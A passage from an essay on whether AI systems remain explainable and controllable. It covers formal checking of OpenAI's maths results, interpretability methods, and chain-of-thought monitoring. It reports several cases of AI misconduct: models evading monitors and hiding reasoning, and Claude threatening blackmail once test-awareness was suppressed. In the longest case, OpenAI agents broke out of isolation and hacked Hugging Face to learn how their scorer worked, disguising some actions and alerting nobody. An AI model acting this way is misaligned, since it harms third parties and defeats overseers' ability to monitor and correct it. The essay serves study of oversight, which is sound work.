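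Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code published alongside it in September. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the code requires five. Another bound differs in both its content and the argument for it. The researchers say that the code establishes the theorem but leaves the written argument unchecked. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

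The situation resembles Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. The written paper may justify the theorem perfectly well, but the computer checked a different argument, so people who study the paper to learn why the theorem holds are reading a proof that has no certificate. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests organising formal proofs so that each named notion and lemma in the text has its own counterpart in the code. People could then compare the two, though no computation would guarantee that they match.

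Most of the October results have no Lean code. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, but the share of main results with one was still about 42 percent, the same as in October, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reviewed the affair on 29 November. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, which left 719. The cause was a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI revised 14 other texts.

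No one has yet checked the remaining results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An error in one result could also undermine others that depend on it. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, one of the most important in the collection, relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

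People are slower to understand machine results than to check them. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof even now.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is a purer case. The company announced in October that a model had proved the theory mathematically consistent, and it asked five outside physicists to assess the claim. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines of it, addressed the right problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They said "we do not claim to fully understand"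 the 1,147-page written proof. They therefore accept the result because a computer checked it, without fully understanding why it holds. OpenAI chose the reviewers itself, and it had not released the written proof, so other mathematicians could not yet try to understand it better.

There are good reasons to doubt that such proofs are incomprehensible in Yampolskiy's sense. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a victory of human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

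Some of the difficulty also comes from bad writing. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who described some of the October texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. A badly written proof can be impossible to follow even when the idea behind it is easy to understand, and a better writer can fix that.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra found a proof of a conjecture on 27 September, and the mathematician Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days working out what it meant and rewriting it into one they understood. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that OpenAI published its own proof of the same conjecture four hours before Kogler posted his version, which he considers much better.

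If every family in the October release took two people ten days, the whole collection would take 7,440 days of work, or about thirty years for a single mathematician. The hardest results would surely take longer than Kogler's. The profession is large enough to do that much work, but OpenAI released everything in one evening and has published more since. More than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already signed a declaration against solutions detached from human understanding. They fear the pace of such results, which premise 3 discusses, and that pace would be a serious problem even if people could understand each of these proofs.

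## How much of today's AI systems can be explained

Premise 3 is that the gap between what AI systems do and what people can explain widens as learning becomes more efficient. This applies the Fields medallists' worry about pace to the systems themselves. Explanations of language models come mainly from the values inside the network and from the written chain of thought. During 2025 and 2026, researchers got better at reading those values, while the leading models' chains of thought became less informative.

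### Tracing a circuit

Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing, a method they published in March 2025, to find the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The method gets around superposition by replacing part of the network with something easier to read.

A language model is a stack of layers. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between words, and another part processes the information at each word. The researchers train a replacement network to reproduce what the units in this other part do, but they give it far more features (30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku) and train it to use only a few at a time. In the small example of superposition, the replacement network would have three features instead of two units, one each for bridge, French and code. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

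To trace one answer, researchers run the prompt through the replacement model. They keep attention fixed as it was in the original model and add correction terms wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activity times a fixed number, and these effects add up.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature promoting the answer "Austin" has a value of 2.0. A "Texas" feature with activity 2 and a connection strength of 0.6 contributes 1.2 of that. A "name a capital" feature with activity 1.5 and a connection strength of 0.4 contributes 0.6, and correction terms supply the last 0.2. So the "Texas" feature accounts for 60 percent of the value, and 10 percent is unexplained. The researchers repeat this calculation backwards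 through the layers, drop the weak links and get a diagram that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

The diagram describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently, so the researchers also change the values shown in the diagram in the original model. When they changed the values for "Texas" to those for "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that these diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are among those successes. The prompts were short, and the researchers themselves judged what was satisfying, so the figure doesn't measure what share of a model's ordinary work the method could explain. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, they also can't see why the model attended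 to the word "Dallas", only what it did with that word.

### Doubts about taking networks apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that trying to explain AI models through their internal mechanisms is the wrong approach. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which nobody understands by following every part. A model can take up a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone could compress its workings into an explanation a person could understand. They also cite work from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that chose the letter in a multiple-choice test. Their explanation held up only partly when the format of the questions changed.

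Hendrycks and Hiscott's compression argument resembles Rao's theorem about short explanations and has the same weakness, because it counts only against a short account of everything a model does, which few people need. They would still study the inside of networks, but they would start with large patterns that represent whole concepts and leave the individual connections alone, as a meteorologist works with pressure and temperature instead of molecules.

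Google DeepMind's interpretability team developed its own doubts through experiments. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders, a close relative of Anthropic's replacement network, did worse than linear probes at spotting harmful requests of kinds that had not appeared in training. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of the network's internal values that engineers fit to labelled examples of one concept. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. The team would instead work on particular safety problems, try the simplest method first and judge progress by measurable results.

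A probe can detect a harmful request without showing how the model arrives at its answer. The shift in aims from explanation to detection is therefore a loss for anyone who wanted explanations, though it may well be the best way to catch dangerous behaviour.

### Reading unspoken words

The Jacobian lens, a method from July 2026, is closer to what these sceptics had asked for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it to look for internal patterns that a model could put into words, whether or not the model was about to do so.

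A slight change to the values at a middle layer of the network passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers calculate how much the model's final values change for a small change in each value at a layer, and average the results over a thousand texts into a single table per layer, J. To read a set of values h, they multiply it by J and then by W, the table the model itself uses to turn its final values into word scores. Apart from a rescaling step, the result is W × J × h, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers take the highest-scoring words as the reading of h.

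Averaging over a thousand texts strongly affects which word the lens shows. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the internal pattern for a spider makes the word "8" more likely. In most other texts, the pattern doesn't have this effect but does make the word "spider" more likely, so "spider" should rank highest in the average. The lens did show "spider" partway through the network, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

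To find out whether the model uses these patterns, the researchers swapped one for another and left everything else alone. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives these results:

| Pattern swapped | Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider for ant | Give the number of legs | 8 | 6 |
| France for China | Name the capital | Paris | Beijing |
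| Spanish for French | Name the language of a passage | Spanish | French |
| Spanish for French | Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Spanish for French | Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

The last row shows that the lens misses some of what the model uses. The model must register that the passage is in Spanish to continue it, but it doesn't use the pattern that the lens finds to do so. The patterns that the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently, classified the tone of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

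The lens covers a small part of the network's activity, but that part does much of the network's deliberate reasoning. The lens may be less useful for explaining routine decisions. If a bank used a language model to sort loan applications, the model might sort them more in the way it judges the tone of a text than in the way it works out how many legs a spider has. The lens could then show little of what determined the decisions.

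The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that many parts of the network read from and write to these patterns. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the method is equally useful for explanation either way.

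The lens sometimes shows things that the model's text leaves out. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found material it could use for blackmail. It behaved well, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. An auditor who had read only the transcripts would have judged the model too favorably.

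Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and their replies appeared as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of these experts, Neel Nanda, leads the Google DeepMind team that had turned to more practical aims. He repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and found the main claims convincing. He expects the lens to help suggest what might be going on in a model, but also to raise many false alarms and miss important things. He adds that hardly any existing method does better.

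The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. But it takes much less work than circuit tracing. According to Nanda, ten short texts seem to be enough to build the table, which developers could do even for the largest models. In early 2025 a person needed hours to understand the circuit-tracing diagram for one prompt, whereas the lens produces a list of words that takes seconds to read, though working out what the words mean together may take much longer.

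### Why the reasoning text carries information

The other way to explain a language model is to read what it writes while it works. How the model computes gives reason to expect this text to be informative when a task is hard.

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. For each one, it passes values through its layers once, in order, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps. Each layer can also use values computed for earlier words, but only those from the layers below it, so this adds no steps. But the word the model has just written goes back in at the first layer, which lets the model continue a calculation that was too long for one pass.

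Suppose a problem takes 60 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a network can do 6 steps per pass. It needs at least ten passes, and after each of the first nine it must write a note that carries the result forward. A person can read these notes. A network that can do 20 steps per pass needs only two notes, and one that can do all 60 needs none.

Because of this, a model needs to write its reasoning down. It may also write down reasoning that it doesn't need, because training has made that a habit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers look in reasoning text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile. It points out that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning the model needs to write down from reasoning it writes out of habit. In the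 hint experiments, for example, a model can adopt the suggested answer in very few steps, so it doesn't need to write the hint down.

Several changes could reduce what people can learn from a model's written reasoning. Developers may limit its length to save money. If training punishes a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of the text. Designers may also build models that reason more in internal values and less in words. Korbak and colleagues note that this limits what people can see even if nothing in training rewards concealment.

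### Measuring monitorability

A monitorability test measures how reliably an overseer, usually another language model called the monitor, can detect a model's relevant behaviour or intentions from its chain of thought and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such tests of three types.

- Researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
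- They set a problem with only a few possible routes to the answer, which human experts have listed, and check whether the monitor can tell which route the model took.
- They choose a property of the result that they can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines the score as the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheating programs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every program scores zero because it clears none of the honest ones. One that decides by coin toss scores about 0.25.

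This standard is less strict than faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written reasoning. The reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it.

The results in December 2025 were reassuring. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier. In almost every test, reading a model's reasoning worked better than looking only at its actions and answers. Two large training runs did not seriously reduce monitorability. The weakest result came from a test of flattery, which fits Young's results on hints that involved social pressure.

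Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier by another method. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything the person would need to reach the same answer. The leading models did well on both, though Emmons and colleagues stress that their method doesn't test models that try to evade a monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI published a further encouraging result, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

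One early sign of decline was a measurement error. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, the monitor's score dropped late in a training run. Guan and colleagues had run each problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without, and kept the problems on which the hint seemed to have an effect. But even a hint that does nothing will seem effective by chance on nearly half the problems, so the monitor's score fell when it failed to detect an influence that didn't exist. The researchers now use 18 of each 30 runs to select the problems and the other 12 to calculate the score. With that correction, too few valid problems remained late in the run to report a score, and the apparent drop disappeared.

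### The decline in 2026

The next reported drop has no such explanation so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's more detailed documentation called the decrease "substantial".

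OpenAI said that the findings came largely from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that it had seen no evidence of secret reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In its other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still took the trend seriously and wrote that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

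A model that breaks rules less often can still leave more violations undetected if monitoring is weaker. Suppose an older model breaks a rule in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 9 of those violations, while a newer model breaks a rule in only 5 but the monitor catches 3. Undetected violations double from one to two per 1,000 tasks, even though the newer model breaks rules half as often.

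The decline may be partly due to how developers build the models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, in which values pass through some of the layers more than once before the model produces a word. In the 60-step problem, looping would let the model do more steps per pass and write fewer notes. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow the reasoning.

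In November OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It assessed monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, as did lower perplexity, meaning less uncertainty about the next word of a text. Training by trial and error or on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning text. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

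The perplexity result is the most direct evidence for premise 3. Lower perplexity means a model has learned more from its training text, and here better learning itself is associated with less visible reasoning. But OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at getting past a monitor.

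Later reports also suggest that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. By 2 December it had evidence from its own tests, and it wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable "are weakening".

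Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning text that is informative about its output. For example, if a reader thinks yes and no are equally likely, and then knows from the reasoning which answer the model will give, the text has supplied one bit of information. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models after earlier training had made the models' reasoning text less informative, and monitorability improved in all three.

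That is good evidence that the decline can be reversed, at least in research models. But the reward may have a weakness, because an explanation can let a reader predict an output without describing what caused it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school. A reader could have predicted the exact answer from that explanation, but the model had found it another way.

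### When one AI system explains another

People can't label 30 million features by hand, so researchers use language models for much of the work. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain every unit in a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a unit strongly and wrote a short description, such as "words about bridges". It then used only the description to predict how active the unit would be on each word of other passages, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activity. Of 307,200 units, more than 1,000, or about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8. Most scored poorly, partly because many units have no single meaning.

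The scoring step makes this method useful because it lets people check GPT-4's description instead of trusting it. Anyone can compare the predictions with the actual activity, even without understanding how GPT-4 works.

Some explanations can't be tested this way. If an AI system reports that another has no hidden aims, no short list of numbers will confirm the report. The overseer could ask a third system to check it, but would then need a reason to trust that system. Lean avoids this regress in mathematics because its checker is a program small enough for people to examine, however complicated the proof. Researchers have no comparable checker for claims about a network's aims.

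AISI ran into this problem when it used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it had only a record of the other model's actions, and 51 percent when it also had the full chain of thought. Explanations similarly made people in Bansal's study more likely to accept wrong answers.

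OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor the reason for the difference, so this one result is weak evidence. Exame also mentions other research in which reading the chain of thought revealed problems that actions alone did not, as it did in most of OpenAI's tests in 2025. But AISI warns that models from the same family may miss the same problems. More computing power won't remove that risk, which makes a check by a related model less valuable than it seems. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective.

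### Who understands how a model came about

A model can also be hard to explain because nobody followed how it was developed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as measured in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

"Leads" is one level on Anthropic's own scale, and people still supervise the work at that level. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led, so the measurement depends partly on the judgement of the systems it measures. Employees can still read Claude's code and reports, so the figure doesn't mean that people can't explain 26 percent of what Anthropic builds. A project led by a human colleague may be just as unfamiliar to everyone else in the company.

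If AI systems let a company run four times as many experiments with the same number of people, each experiment gets a quarter of the human attention it got before. The choices that shape a model, such as which examples to leave out of its training, may then be recorded without anyone having thought about them. This kind of opacity comes from a shortage of time, and a company can reduce it by hiring more reviewers or slowing down.

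On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements to let four independent assessors examine some of its work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside models, partly to monitor training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they won't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

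### Which way the gap is moving

Explanation of the inside of the network has clearly advanced since early 2025, but so have the models, and no common measure shows which advanced faster. Anthropic's "quarter" in 2025 was a share of prompts, while its "less than a tenth" in 2026 is a share of internal activity, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Premise 3 may or may not be true of this source, and the way to find out is to repeat the same test on successive models.

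The evidence on reasoning text is better, because OpenAI has compared successive models with similar tests. It supports premise 3 from GPT-6 Astra onwards. Earlier evidence went against the premise, since the reasoning models of 2025 were more capable than earlier chatbots and also wrote down more of their working. Developers control some causes of the recent decline in how much reasoning text reveals, such as looped designs, but at least one cause, better learning from text, is something they won't want to give up.

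AI systems that write explanations can produce far more of them than people could, which helps when the explanations come with a test but may do harm when they don't. By Anthropic's own measure, AI systems lead a fast-rising share of AI development work, but that figure doesn't show how well the company's staff understand the results.

Much may depend on whether the Jacobian lens can recover the steps that newer models no longer write down. It can sometimes pick up unwritten steps, as Gurnee and colleagues showed for short chains, such as the one from webs to spider to eight legs. Reading a plan with dozens of unwritten steps would be much harder, and most of its steps might not correspond to any single word.

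## Whether people can command what they cannot explain

If no tool ever recovers those unwritten steps, people will understand the newest models less well. Whether they will also lose command of them depends on premise 4, that people cannot command what they cannot explain. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had a similar worry for a different reason. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but feared that they would understand it too late.

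### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Machines often act faster than people can follow, so people may see what was wrong only after the damage is done. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off without understanding how its machinery worked, if he had known in time that it was making too many bottles.

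Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are healthy but send back no information about the position of his limbs, so he can't stand up. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to press it.

Wiener thought that learning made the problem worse. Checkers programs could adjust the weight they gave to different features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that such programs escape their makers' "completely effective control". The makers no longer understood many of the steps by which a program reached its moves, so they were less able to foresee harm in time to intervene. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

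Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He had not changed his mind when he later commented, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, on an older paper by Wiener. He called that paper level-headed, unlike the 1960 one, and wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

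The two men could both be right. Samuel had written the rule by which his program changed its weights, and everything the program did followed from that rule and the games it played. He still couldn't tell in advance which move would beat him. The "subsidiary" intentions a machine derives from a person's goal can include steps the person would have rejected, like the needless moves of Koza's block-stacking program. Samuel's reply is a good argument that people remain responsible for what their machines do, but it doesn't show that people can foresee what the machines will do.

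### What each power needs

Command consists of the powers to instruct, foresee, correct and stop. A bank has a fair amount of each, even over a lending network that nobody can read.

A bank can command a neural network that assesses loan applicants without anyone knowing why it refused a particular applicant. The bank can change the score an applicant needs to get a loan. It can estimate how many loans will default next year by checking how earlier predictions turned out. If the network refuses too many people who have just moved house, the bank can add more such people to the training records, retrain the network and test it again. It can also switch the network off and return the files to its loan officers.

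| Power | What is often enough | Where that runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | A good record of following instructions | Orders that conflict or leave something unsaid |
| Foresee | Statistics from similar cases | Conditions unlike the tested ones |
| Correct | Retraining, followed by new tests | Faults with an unknown cause, which may return in another form |
| Stop | A working switch and an alarm | Harm that happens before anyone reacts, or a system nobody can do without |

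So premise 4 is false as a general claim. The important questions are how often people face the conditions listed on the right of the table, and whether an explanation would help them there.

### Drugs, dogs and employees

The best-known case against the premise is the philosopher Alex London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They could do so responsibly because trials and experience had shown what the drugs do. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it usually is in medicine, carefully checking a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works.

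Explanations can also make people overconfident. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Such beats are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors expected that suppressing them would save lives. The drugs did suppress them, and the harm became clear only when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

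People command animals on similar terms. A guide dog's owner can't inspect its brain, but she knows how trainers selected and tested it, and she holds the harness. Trainers even teach the dog to refuse an order to step into traffic, so good command sometimes includes disobedience the owner would want.

Employees are a closer comparison, because a manager instructs them in words and they use judgement in carrying out the instructions. She can't read their brains either, but she can ask a clerk why he did something, and he shares most of her concepts. He also works at human speed and has a salary and a reputation to lose. A company can't assume that it has these protections with an AI system. Wiener pointed out that command has limits even among people, since a clever Greek slave must often have directed the Roman who owned him.

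### Where testing runs out

Doctors can use a drug trial to predict how a drug will affect future patients because human bodies are much alike and the drug stays the same. Those predictions can fail when future patients differ from the ones in the trial, as happened with thalidomide. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a safe sedative, and it was fairly safe for most adults. But its makers had not tested it in pregnancy, and it harmed more than 10,000 children before doctors noticed the pattern and the company withdrew it in 1961.

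Doctors needed only statistics to see that thalidomide had to be withdrawn. In 1998 American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy, under strict rules to keep pregnant women away from it, although researchers did not identify the protein through which it harms the embryo until 2010. So people could stop the drug and safely restrict its use before they could explain the harm. To foresee the harm, however, they would have needed either the right test or some reason to think of pregnancy.

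AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, work in far more varied conditions than a pill does. Suppose a developer gives an agent 3,000 tasks and it never exceeds its permissions. If it broke the rules once in every thousand tasks on average, a clean record would occur only about 5 percent of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But an agent that handles a million tasks a day could still break the rules hundreds of times a day, and the calculation holds only if those million tasks resemble the 3,000. An explanation can help developers decide where to look for failures. Once Pomerleau knew that his Humvee steered by the grass, he could predict which roads it would fail on without driving them.

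Correction has the same weakness. A bank that finds its network unfair to people who have moved house can retrain it until it passes the test, but the network may only have learned to treat those particular cases differently. If the real cause is that it penalizes any gap in an applicant's records, it will still be unfair to people back from a year abroad. The bank can correct this properly without understanding a billion weights, but it does need to know that the gaps are the cause.

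A human supervisor who sees only the output may add little protection. Suppose the network is right about 98 percent of applicants, and a loan officer judging the same files alone is right about 80 percent, with mistakes unrelated to the network's. In 1,000 cases he will disagree with the network about 212 times, and he will be wrong in 196 of those cases and the network in 16. An officer who has learned this from experience will sensibly stop objecting, and so will approve the network's 16 mistakes. He could do better if he could tell the 16 from the 196, and a faithful reason for each refusal might let him do so. An unfaithful reason could make him even readier to accept the network's decisions, as Bansal's experiments suggest.

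### A switch nobody can afford to use

A switch can also fail because people are slow to reach it. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training gained internet access although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take 900 in that time. The alarm and the switch both worked without anyone needing to explain the agent's behaviour, but Wiener's point about speed still applies.

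OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions. It could tolerate the halt, at least for a while, but other users may not be able to.

Suppose the bank gets 2,000 applications a day and once employed 100 loan officers, who handled 20 each. After some years with the network, it employs ten. If it switches the network off, they can handle 200 applications a day, and the backlog grows by 1,800 a day. The directors can still switch the network off, but they will find reasons not to. Kaczynski warned that a whole civilisation could end up in this situation, with machines that people can't turn off.

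The bank's problem would be just as bad if the network were a readable list of rules, so explanations would not solve it. The remedy is to keep enough trained people, or a simpler system, to take over, and to practise the change before it's urgent. Similarly, heart patients who suddenly stop taking beta blockers risk a heart attack, so doctors reduce the dose gradually. A bank that wanted to stop using its network could also do so gradually, hiring officers first.

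Dependence and opacity do reinforce each other, though. Loan officers who have spent years approving scores that came without reasons may no longer be able to judge an application themselves, in which case the bank can't return to human judgment just by rehiring its old staff.

### What the Hugging Face attack explained

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

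OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had the agents' raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files, and from these they worked out why the agents did it. ("Why" here means the aim that an agent's own text gives for its actions.)

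The test's makers estimated that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Their text shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer found by a forbidden route, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the scorer worked. The analysis found that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer, and it seemed to be the main aim of about 60. OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, and by then the agents could already produce answers that would have passed.

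This explanation is useful because it accounts for the choice of target and identifies a false assumption without which there would have been little reason for the attack. It came entirely from reading what the agents wrote, and nobody traced the causes through the network's weights.

METR acknowledges that its findings are uncertain. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The same model had run about 5 percent of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that the investigators were slow to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. At least 96 transcripts also contained actions that the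 agents had disguised, all apparently small experiments. The investigators didn't have time to check the counts of motives carefully.

The explanation also came too late to help anyone control the agents. The instructions had been clear, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified going ahead with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A few objected, including one that vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher because it would be a form of social engineering. The other agent complied. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

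OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, when its agents' activity caused a failure in an internal system. The company investigated, paused some evaluations, closed the security hole it found and moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages agents had left in the old one. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents had begun to exchange messages again. The repair removed one opportunity but did not change the tendency to look for others, which some OpenAI researchers said the models had shown since May.

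Reading the agents' text sooner might have helped, because some of the evidence existed before the attack. A transcript from 26 June describes agents with different tasks helping each other on an improvised message board. People can use such records to command agents only if a person or a reliable program reads them in time. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack had escalated. Most of the agents that coordinated the attack had stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

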